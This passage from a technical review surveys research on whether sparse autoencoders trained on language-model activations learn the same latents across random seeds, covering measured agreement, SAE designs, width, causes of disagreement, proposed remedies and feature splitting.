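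The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, so some latents may have no counterpart however many runs are added, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation. With nine runs, the share was 35%, or about 11,500 of the 32,768 latents in each SAE, so the runs together contain over 100,000 latents that occur in only one of them. A count of distinct latents would therefore depend heavily on how many SAEs the researcher had trained.

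Gerasimov and colleagues used many more runs to estimate how likely each latent is to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Each SAE saw 1 billion tokens of web text in the same order. For latent *i* in a reference run, the estimated probability of reappearing is

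$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(r)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here *N* = 95 is the number of other runs, *d*ᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the latent's decoder direction in the reference run, and *d*ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ is the direction of latent *j* in run *r*. Each term in the sum is 1 if run *r* contains a match and 0 otherwise. A latent with matches in 57 of the 95 runs has an estimated probability of 0.6.

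About 52% of the latents were stable (found in nearly every run) and about 10% were unstable (found in almost none). The average probability that a latent reappeared in a run was about 0.75, which implies that the remaining 38% reappeared in a little over 60% of runs on average.

This average of 0.75 is also the share of latents that have a match in a typical second run, so it is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The stable share of 52% is stricter, because a latent has to reappear in almost every run, and it takes many runs to measure. In a study of nine SAEs, a latent with an 80% chance of reappearing in each run would match in all eight other runs about 17% of the time, and would then appear stable.

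When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the similarity threshold, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every SAE design they compared.

### Sparsity design and *k*

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for five SAE designs on the same layer, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK, the only design not described earlier, trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at several values of *k*.

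| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
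| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 SAEs had almost no unstable latents, which fits the earlier belief that SAEs were stable across seeds. They also reconstructed the activations less well. The L1 SAE with an L0 of 62 explained 83% of the variance, while the TopK SAE with an L0 of 64 explained 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

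The trade-off does not always hold, though. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 explained as much variance as TopK at 80, and its share of unstable latents was about a third of TopK's. The L1 SAE at 91 explained nearly as much variance as TopK at 32 and had a larger share of stable latents (76% against 62%), but it used almost three times as many latents per token.

Within TopK, raising *k* from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction and more than doubled the unstable share. Paulo and Belrose also found that a larger *k* reduced the overlap between seeds. On GPT-2, they too found more overlap in L1 SAEs than in TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They mention width as another possible reason for the high agreement in earlier studies, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for Braun and colleagues' result, because their L1 SAE still had about 26,000 live latents.

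Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They measured the mean similarity of matched decoder directions (PW-MCC) for seven SAE designs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
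| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it to be closer to a count of active latents.

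Dead latents probably explain part of the reversal. Song and colleagues report that their L1 and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia had many latents that fired very rarely or never, and PW-MCC averages over every latent in the dictionary. For example, if half of an SAE's latents were live, with a mean similarity of 0.82, and the other half were dead, with a mean of 0.1, the overall mean would be 0.46, close to the L1 score on Pythia. The L1 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues can't have had many such latents, since only 0.3% to 0.6% of their latents were unstable. Their training recipe includes an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

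Even among live latents, rare ones agreed less between runs than frequent ones. In two TopK runs on Pythia, the 127 rarest matched pairs fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and had a mean similarity of 0.51. The 33 most frequent pairs fired on more than 2.7% of tokens and had a mean similarity of 0.96.

Song and colleagues also chose each design's sparsity setting by its PW-MCC, so their scores are the best from a range of settings. For TopK on Pythia, the best *k* was 20, the smallest of the six values they tried. On Gemma it was 80, so a smaller *k* does not always bring more agreement. The ranking of designs also differed between models, with JumpReLU sixth on one and second on the other. The finding that TopK is less stable than L1 is therefore specific to the training recipes and models tested.

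### Width and layer

Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds, and that longer training increased this fraction. Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they increased the width of TopK SAEs from 16,384 to 65,536 latents.

| Language model and layer | Stable at 16,384 | Stable at 65,536 | Unstable at 16,384 | Unstable at 65,536 |
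|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Agreement improved with width at layer 4 of both smaller models. It fell sharply with width at layer 7 of Pythia, where nearly half the latents of the widest SAE were unstable. On Gemma, the share of stable latents fell while the unstable share stayed low, so most of the drop was offset by growth in the middle group, whose latents reappear in only some runs. These results don't support a general rule that wider SAEs agree less.

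In GPT-2, the deeper layers had more stable latents and fewer unstable ones. In Pythia, however, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Small differences in these tables deserve little weight, because two experiments on layer 7 of GPT-2 at the same width gave different results. The stable share was 52% in the main experiment and 45% in the width comparison, and the unstable share was 10% and 8%, respectively.

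### From 30% shared to a mean of 0.80

The published results range from 30% agreement to about 0.80, but these numbers measure different things.

| Study | Activations | Width | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Share with encoder and decoder matches of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
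| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | Share with a decoder match of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | Mean decoder similarity | 0.79 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | Mean decoder similarity | 0.82 |

A single set of latents can produce both a high mean and a low shared fraction. Suppose two SAEs have ten latents each, and both matchings choose the same partners, with these invented similarities:

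| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Encoder | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The mean decoder similarity is 0.80. Seven of the ten pairs reach 0.7 on the decoder, so a decoder-only rule gives a shared fraction of 70%. Only three pairs reach 0.7 on both the encoder and the decoder, so the strict rule gives 30%.

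This example depends on the encoder condition. If a share *s* of the pairs have decoder similarities of at least 0.7, and none are negative, the mean must lie between 0.7*s* and *s* + 0.7(1 − *s*). For *s* = 0.3 this range is 0.21 to 0.79, so the mean could not be 0.80 if only 30% of pairs had decoder similarities of at least 0.7. In practice, the encoder condition may remove fewer latents than it does here, since Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

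The published details allow a rough comparison, on a common scale, of the Pythia-160M results from Paulo and Belrose with those from Song and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose's two clusters had averages of 0.72 and 0.33, so their overall mean must be below 0.72, compared with 0.82 for Song and colleagues.

In one pair of TopK runs, Song and colleagues found that 13,640 of about 16,400 matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Together with the counts in the lower similarity ranges and the mean of 0.82, this implies that between about 54% and 83% of pairs had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The strict share in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs was 42%. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the apparent gap, but Song and colleagues' SAEs did agree more.

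Several differences between the recipes could explain the rest. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia as Paulo and Belrose and picked the value of *k* that gave the most agreement. They also used the residual stream, whereas Paulo and Belrose used the output of an MLP. Training length should have the opposite effect, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training increases overlap. The number of latents can't explain the difference on its own, because the Gemma SAEs had twice as many as Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs and still reached a mean of 0.79. Nobody has gone step by step from one recipe to the other, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

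Whether 0.7 is the right similarity cut-off depends on what the matched latents respond to. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the latents in a sample of matched pairs and rate how alike the two descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Some pairs in the lower range still seemed to represent the same concept. In one, both descriptions were about the word "yellow" and the rating was 9, but a cut-off of 0.7 would count the pair as unshared.

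Agreement is also an imperfect guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where the true directions are known. They measured recovery as the mean similarity between learned and true directions, computed in the same way as PW-MCC. When a TopK SAE had as many latents as there were features, recovery was 0.97, and agreement between runs rose along with recovery during training. With 160 latents for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77, because each run had several good candidates for the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60.

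A score near 0.8 on a real language model could therefore come from an SAE that has found nearly all the features and has more latents than it needs, or from one that has recovered the features only approximately. Disagreement between runs is not always a fault, although the recovery view treats it as one.

### The seed compared with other choices

Seed agreement also provides a baseline for judging other training changes. On GPT-2 small, about 55% of latents match between two seeds at a width of 12,288. Switching between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU leaves 54% to 60% matching on the same text, and changing *k* among 16, 32 and 64 leaves 43% to 56%. Because a new seed alone leaves about 45% of latents unmatched, a similar share after switching designs can't by itself be attributed to the design. Changing the training text has a much larger effect. Only 6% to 29% of latents match between SAEs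 trained on different text collections, and the match is lowest between simple children's stories and general web text.

Changing the loss can also change the latents more than changing the seed does. Braun and colleagues found that ordinary L1 SAEs agreed well across seeds, but that the latents of an end-to-end SAE were on average far from those of an ordinary one. When they added a penalty on later layers to the end-to-end loss, many latents were close to those of the ordinary SAE, but a separate group was still very different.

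SAEs can look more alike when they start from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped Balagansky and colleagues match latents between SAEs from adjacent layers in that collection. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with SAEs that start from different seeds to find out how much of such a match comes from the language model.

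## Why runs disagree, and what brings them closer

Researchers have offered three explanations for the disagreement between seeds. Rare latents may get too little training, training may stop at different local optima, or the loss may have several equally good solutions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem that helps to separate them. It compares an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data with one trained on all of it. As the amount of data grows, the two arrive at the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from order, if four conditions hold:

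- Both runs minimise the same loss.
- The loss on the training data approaches the loss over all possible activations.
- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.
- Only one set of directions achieves that loss.

If runs that differ only in seed still disagree, then they had too little data, training got stuck before reaching a best solution, or the loss has more than one best solution. More training tokens would fix a shortage of data but would not help if the loss has several best solutions.

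### What unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the stable and unstable latents of their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. On average, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. More of the stable latents also had a high average activation when they fired.

To measure how much each group matters, they set the activations of some latents to zero and recorded the change in explained variance and in the language model's next-token loss. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents fire less often. At the average frequencies, this removes about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group (4 × 0.18 against 0.44), although those firings tend to be weaker. Even so, removing the unstable latents changed explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on next-token loss, while removing a quarter as many stable latents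 did much more damage.

The two groups also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents typically concern spelling, such as words starting with "Div" or "Tro", while those of stable latents typically concern phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents whose descriptions predicted their firing well, the word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. For the word "phrase", the figures are 4% and 32%. Given 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

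Most of these SAEs' contribution to reconstruction is therefore reproducible. Conclusions based on a rare latent for a word fragment are the most likely to change with the seed.

### Rare features and training length

Learning a rare feature only slightly reduces an SAE's total reconstruction error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this with synthetic data in which a few features are common and most are rare. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

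Whether an SAE learns a rare feature depends on how it is designed and trained as well as on the number of examples. The four designs were trained on features with the same frequencies but recovered very different shares of them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a similar result with 16,384 synthetic features in 768 dimensions. Preventing inactive latents, for example by restarting them during training, substantially improved recovery, including of rare features. A different training method, BeFOND, did better still at every frequency.

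On real activations, the average unstable latent has plenty of examples to learn from. It fires on 0.18% of tokens, or 1.8 million times in the billion tokens that Gerasimov and colleagues used to train their main SAEs. They also varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off, at about 10% after 1 billion tokens and about 8% after 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Some unstable latents fire much less often than average and might still benefit from more data, but a tenfold increase made little difference for most unstable latents.

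#### How much data a reproducible dictionary needs

To study shorter training, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents each SAE had in common with its reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| Language model | SAE design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
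| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. For BatchTopK on Gemma, loss recovered was on average only 0.007 lower at 5 million tokens than at 500 million, and 0.002 lower at 25 and 50 million. Gao and colleagues warned that loss recovered can be high even when reconstruction is imperfect, so these small gaps may correspond to larger differences in reconstruction error. Even so, an SAE can preserve the model's predictions almost as well as the reference while sharing few latents with it.

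It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed and used each activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, these can't both be true, since 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the runs with less data also had fewer steps, the comparison mixes the effects of the two.

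The runs may also have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues do not give seeds in their description of the setup, but they list three example pairs of matched latents from ReLU SAEs on Gemma. In two of the pairs, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). Each SAE had at least 16,384 latents, so if the two runs had started from independent random weights, the chance of two or more such coincidences in three pairs would be about one in 90 million. The two SAEs almost certainly started from the same weights, which would let many latents keep the same index. The examples don't show whether the BatchTopK runs also shared starting weights.

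If the SAEs started from the same weights, they would look more alike than SAEs from independent runs. A shared start could also explain why the paper found that, at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma, although the mean decoder similarity was only 0.45. One of the example pairs with identical index numbers has a mean similarity below 0.2, and such a weak match could result from the shared starting weights.

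There is no second 500-million-token run with a different seed, so it is unclear whether 29% agreement is close to what full training would give or far below it.

### Local optima

Training can get stuck when one latent represents a blend of two features and another latent is dead, as in the earlier example with three features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that are equally common and never occur together. Suppose the live latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½). For either feature, the latent's activation is 1 and the reconstruction is (½, ½), so the squared error summed over both features is 1. A separate latent for each feature would reduce it to zero.

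Changing only the decoder doesn't help, because (½, ½) is the average of the two targets, and changing only the encoder doesn't help either, because an activation of 1 is the best choice for both features. Tang and colleagues call such a point a partial minimum.

The direction of the blend is also arbitrary. If the latent's encoder and decoder directions are both (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0° and 90°, the error is sin²θ on the first feature and cos²θ on the second. The two errors always add up to 1, so two runs that get stuck this way can learn quite different latents with exactly the same loss.

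Tang and colleagues prove that partial minima like this are common when features are very sparse, even if the SAE has enough latents for all of them. Every way of dividing the features into groups, with one latent per group, gives a partial minimum if at least one group has several features and an encoder can produce that division. Ten perpendicular features allow 115,974 such divisions. Gradient training may still escape some of these points, because it changes the encoder and decoder together, while a partial minimum only rules out improvements from changing one of them alone.

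There is some evidence that real SAEs stop at worse solutions than they could reach. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and restarting dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than ordinary training. They did not measure whether restarting also makes different seeds agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss for dead latents, and about a tenth of their latents were still unstable.

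### Several solutions with the same loss

Even with perfect optimisation, runs would disagree if very different dictionaries had the same loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 runs on synthetic data in which the reconstruction error was close to its minimum, yet fewer than 4% of the true features had a match in the SAE. In one setting, the training loss was almost identical across 20 seeds. But the latents fired 10 to 28 times as often as the true features, so these SAEs had found dense solutions. The result therefore shows that good reconstruction does not determine the dictionary, but not that equally sparse alternatives exist.

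*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the loss can favour alternatives to the true features, even with unlimited data. Once some latents reconstruct part of the activations, the remaining error changes, and so does the best direction for the next latent. The alternative a run reaches can therefore depend on which latents it learns first.

As a simplified example, suppose that two features point at 0° and 45°, and that an SAE learns one latent at a time. If the first latent learns the 0° feature, it also explains part of the 45° feature. The remainder points at 90°, so the run ends with latents at 0° and 90°. If the first latent learns the 45° feature instead, the remainder of the 0° feature points at −45°, and the run ends with latents at 45° and −45°. Real SAEs train all their latents together and can correct some of this, but latents that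 develop early still affect what is left for the others to learn.

Runs can also differ in how they represent features that occupy several dimensions. Suppose a feature can be anywhere in a plane, and an SAE with an L1 penalty has latents at (1, 0) and (0, 1). To reconstruct the point (0.6, 0.8) exactly, it needs activations of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. A third latent in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would need an activation of only 1, so adding it reduces the penalty. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves more generally that if an SAE's spare latents only duplicate directions it already has, turning one of them to a new direction within the subspace lowers the loss. Training therefore tends to fill the subspace with extra directions. If the activations are spread evenly, the random seed determines where these directions end up, as it did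 for latents on a circle.

#### The region that unstable latents share

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies, using the effective rank of its decoder directions:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values σₖ measure how far the directions extend along each of several perpendicular axes. The effective rank is 10 if they extend equally along ten axes and no others, and close to 1 if they lie almost entirely along one axis. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, or about 65% and 81% of the 768 dimensions.

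They then tested whether this region is the same in every run. They took the *r* main axes of one run's unstable latents and measured how much of another run's unstable latents those axes captured. The answer was nearly as much as the second run's own *r* main axes captured. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked almost equally well on the run it was trained on and on other runs, with F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the definition of unstable. (F1 combines the share of unstable latents found with the share of positive answers that are correct. With a tenth of latents unstable, calling every latent unstable would score about 0.18.)

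So unstable latents tend to point into the same part of the space from run to run, but that part is large. It has about 500 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already capture 65% of any direction on average. Latents from different runs can still differ widely within it, since two random directions in 500 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.2. Two runs could span the whole region without any latent in one having a cosine above 0.7 with a latent in the other.

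#### A synthetic test

To find out whether a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built data with known features:

1. In a space of 32 dimensions, they created 80 ordinary features with directions that could point anywhere.
2. They created 20 more features with directions confined to one plane, a subspace of rank 2.
3. They made each activation by choosing 8 of the 100 features and adding their directions, all at strength 1.
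4. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with different seeds and compared the latents with the true features and with each other.

Latents for the 80 ordinary features reappeared in almost every run and closely matched the true directions. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched less well, but the subspaces they spanned were more alike across seeds than expected by chance. If all features are equally likely, an activation contains 1.6 of the 20 on average. Their sum is a single point in the plane, which many different pairs of latents can reproduce.

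The result shows that this mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. There are two further reasons for caution. First, the plane is too small for the explanation to work by itself, because latents soon fill it, as in the earlier circle example. If two runs each placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, a latent would lack a counterpart within 46° (the paper's usual threshold of 0.7) only about 0.3% of the time. Nearly every latent would then reappear, rather than one in four. Many of the learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane, or the SAEs must have placed far fewer than 20 latents in it.

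The other reason is that the data contained enough information to find the true directions. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, and subtracted everything that the other latents had reconstructed. What remained was approximately one of the true features in the plane. They sorted these remainders into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as decoder directions, which brought the latents substantially closer to the true features. This procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, so it would not work on a real model. When they fixed the improved directions and retrained the encoder, the SAE's reconstruction, measured by explained variance, did not improve.

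### Pooling latents from several runs

Building a dictionary from latents that have already reappeared can make it more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, adding a latent only if its cosine similarity with every latent already kept was below 0.7. They estimated how often each kept latent recurs, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most recurrent, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

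The new SAE had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one and far fewer unstable latents, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs. On *SAEBench*, sparse probing accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and the auto-interpretability score from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores fell slightly on two tests of whether removing a few latents affects only the intended concept, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. An SAE built from the least recurrent latents did worse than one with random initial weights and the same brief training.

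Pooling can't fill a dictionary of this size with stable latents alone. Each run had about 8,500 stable latents, largely the same ones every time, so the remaining places go to latents that recur less often. In one example, the least recurrent latent in the new SAE had a recurrence probability of about 0.3 before the brief training. Afterwards, some latents had moved to directions that recur less often, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. They also note that their method selects from several finished runs, so it does not show that a single training run could be as stable without reconstructing less well.

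### Changing the loss or the weights

Other remedies are meant to make each run more consistent. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Because they keep decoder directions at unit length, the penalty in practice affects only the encoder. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M using three seeds, the penalty raised the share of live latents that met the strict rule from under 2% to about 35%.

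With the penalty, most of the dictionary died. At *k* = 40, only 1,699 latents were still live, where Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. About 35% of these, or roughly 600 latents, were shared, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The number of shared latents therefore roughly doubled, while the fraction shared rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents to test this.

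They also report that adding a latent's direction to the language model's activations changed its output in the expected way in 13.0% of trials for the penalised SAE and 6.3% for the ordinary one. The first figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid description, while all the latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one. Counting the excluded latents as failures would lower the penalised SAE's figure to 8.0%.

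In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) correct each latent's encoder direction so that its inner product with the latent's decoder direction is always 1. For example, if the decoder direction is (1, 0) and the uncorrected encoder direction is (0.4, 0.3), their inner product is 0.4, so the method adds 0.6 times the decoder direction to the encoder direction, which gives (1, 0.3). If an activation is *a* times a latent's decoder direction, the latent reconstructs it perfectly only if its own activation is *a*, which, ignoring biases, requires an inner product of 1. In ordinary SAEs, many latents are near this value, but a substantial group is near zero, and latents in that group tend to be harder to interpret and to have no close match in another SAE.

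On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents, the constraint made SAEs with different seeds more alike throughout training. It also improved reconstruction and almost eliminated dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the original disagreement to regions of equal loss that different seeds fall into, and argue that the constraint leaves fewer of them. But their similarity measure averages over every latent, so some of the gain could come from having fewer dead latents, which seldom match anything.

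Two other approaches have clearer drawbacks. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This left fewer latents unstable but substantially reduced explained variance. Tang and colleagues added a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions known in advance. On synthetic data with 1,000 features, this raised recovery of the other features from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. To use this method on a language model, researchers would first need to know some of the features.

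### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

Archetypal SAEs limit where decoder directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced them for vision models in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), and reported that they make SAEs more stable. The method first summarises the activations by a set of representative points, usually the centres of clusters found by the k-means algorithm. Each decoder direction must then be a weighted average of these points:

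$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

The rows of *C* are the representative points and the rows of *D* are the decoder directions. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from its average. Tying the directions to the data is meant to give them less freedom to differ between runs.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found a flaw in the evidence. The runs in the original comparison all used the same cluster centres, and each decoder direction started exactly at one of them, so the decoders were identical before training began. The ordinary SAEs they were compared with started from different random weights.

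Brzozowski and Chung tested the constraint without this advantage by giving the archetypal SAEs different random starting weights. They trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M and tracked the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from each latent to its nearest match. With a shared start, the distance between archetypal SAEs stayed at zero. With random starts, it fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence.

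In a second experiment, an ordinary TopK SAE started from the same cluster centres. The table gives the average distance after one-to-one matching and the share of variance explained.

| SAE | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained | Vision model: distance | Vision model: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.542 |
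| TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 | 0.068 | 0.570 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one on both models, and it reconstructed the activations better. The shared start therefore accounts for the reported stability.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that a large average activation inflates cosine similarity. Every cluster centre includes that average, so unrelated centres point in similar directions. On Pythia-160M, pairs of centres had a mean cosine of 0.36, which fell to almost zero after subtracting the average activation. The original paper describes a preprocessing step that would have removed this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung could not find it in the public code.

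They tested one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not search for better settings, so archetypal SAEs may still help elsewhere. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried the method on language-model activations, but left it out of their comparison because they could not get it to reconstruct competitively.

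## How counts change with dictionary size

Researchers choose an SAE's width, so the number of latents does not by itself measure how many features a language model has. But if all latents beyond some width stayed dead or only duplicated others, that width would be an estimate of the number of features.

Reconstruction error shows no such point on GPT-2 small. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares eight L1 SAEs on layer 8, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and L0 between 35 and 44. The squared error fell with every doubling of the width, from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by 6%. But a falling error doesn't show the extra latents match new features, because a wider SAE can also reduce error by dividing old features more finely.

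### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one latent of a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Suppose a language model represents "starts with L", "capital" and "lowercase" as three perpendicular directions of strength 1. A token that starts with a capital L then has the activation (1, 1, 0), and one that starts with a lowercase l has (1, 0, 1). If an SAE without biases has only one latent for these tokens, its best direction is proportional to (2, 1, 1), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each token. With two latents, along (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the error is zero. Each token still activates only one latent, so L0 stays the same while the number of latents doubles, but no single latent represents "starts with L" any more.

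Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair in Gemma Scope. In an SAE with 16,000 latents on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital L. They trained classifiers to recognise a token's first letter from the best *k* latents, and counted a split whenever adding one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second latent raised the score by about 0.08 for L, while no additional latent raised it by as much as 0.01 for N. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

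Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless for interpretation, since both latents are easy to find and understand. But it raises the feature count, because one feature is counted as two.

### Feature absorption

Absorption affects nested features, where one feature (the child) is present only when another (the parent) is. For example, the word "short" is a child of "starts with S", which is also present in many other words. Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE with one latent for each feature can lower its sparsity penalty by turning off the parent's latent whenever the child is present, without changing the reconstruction.

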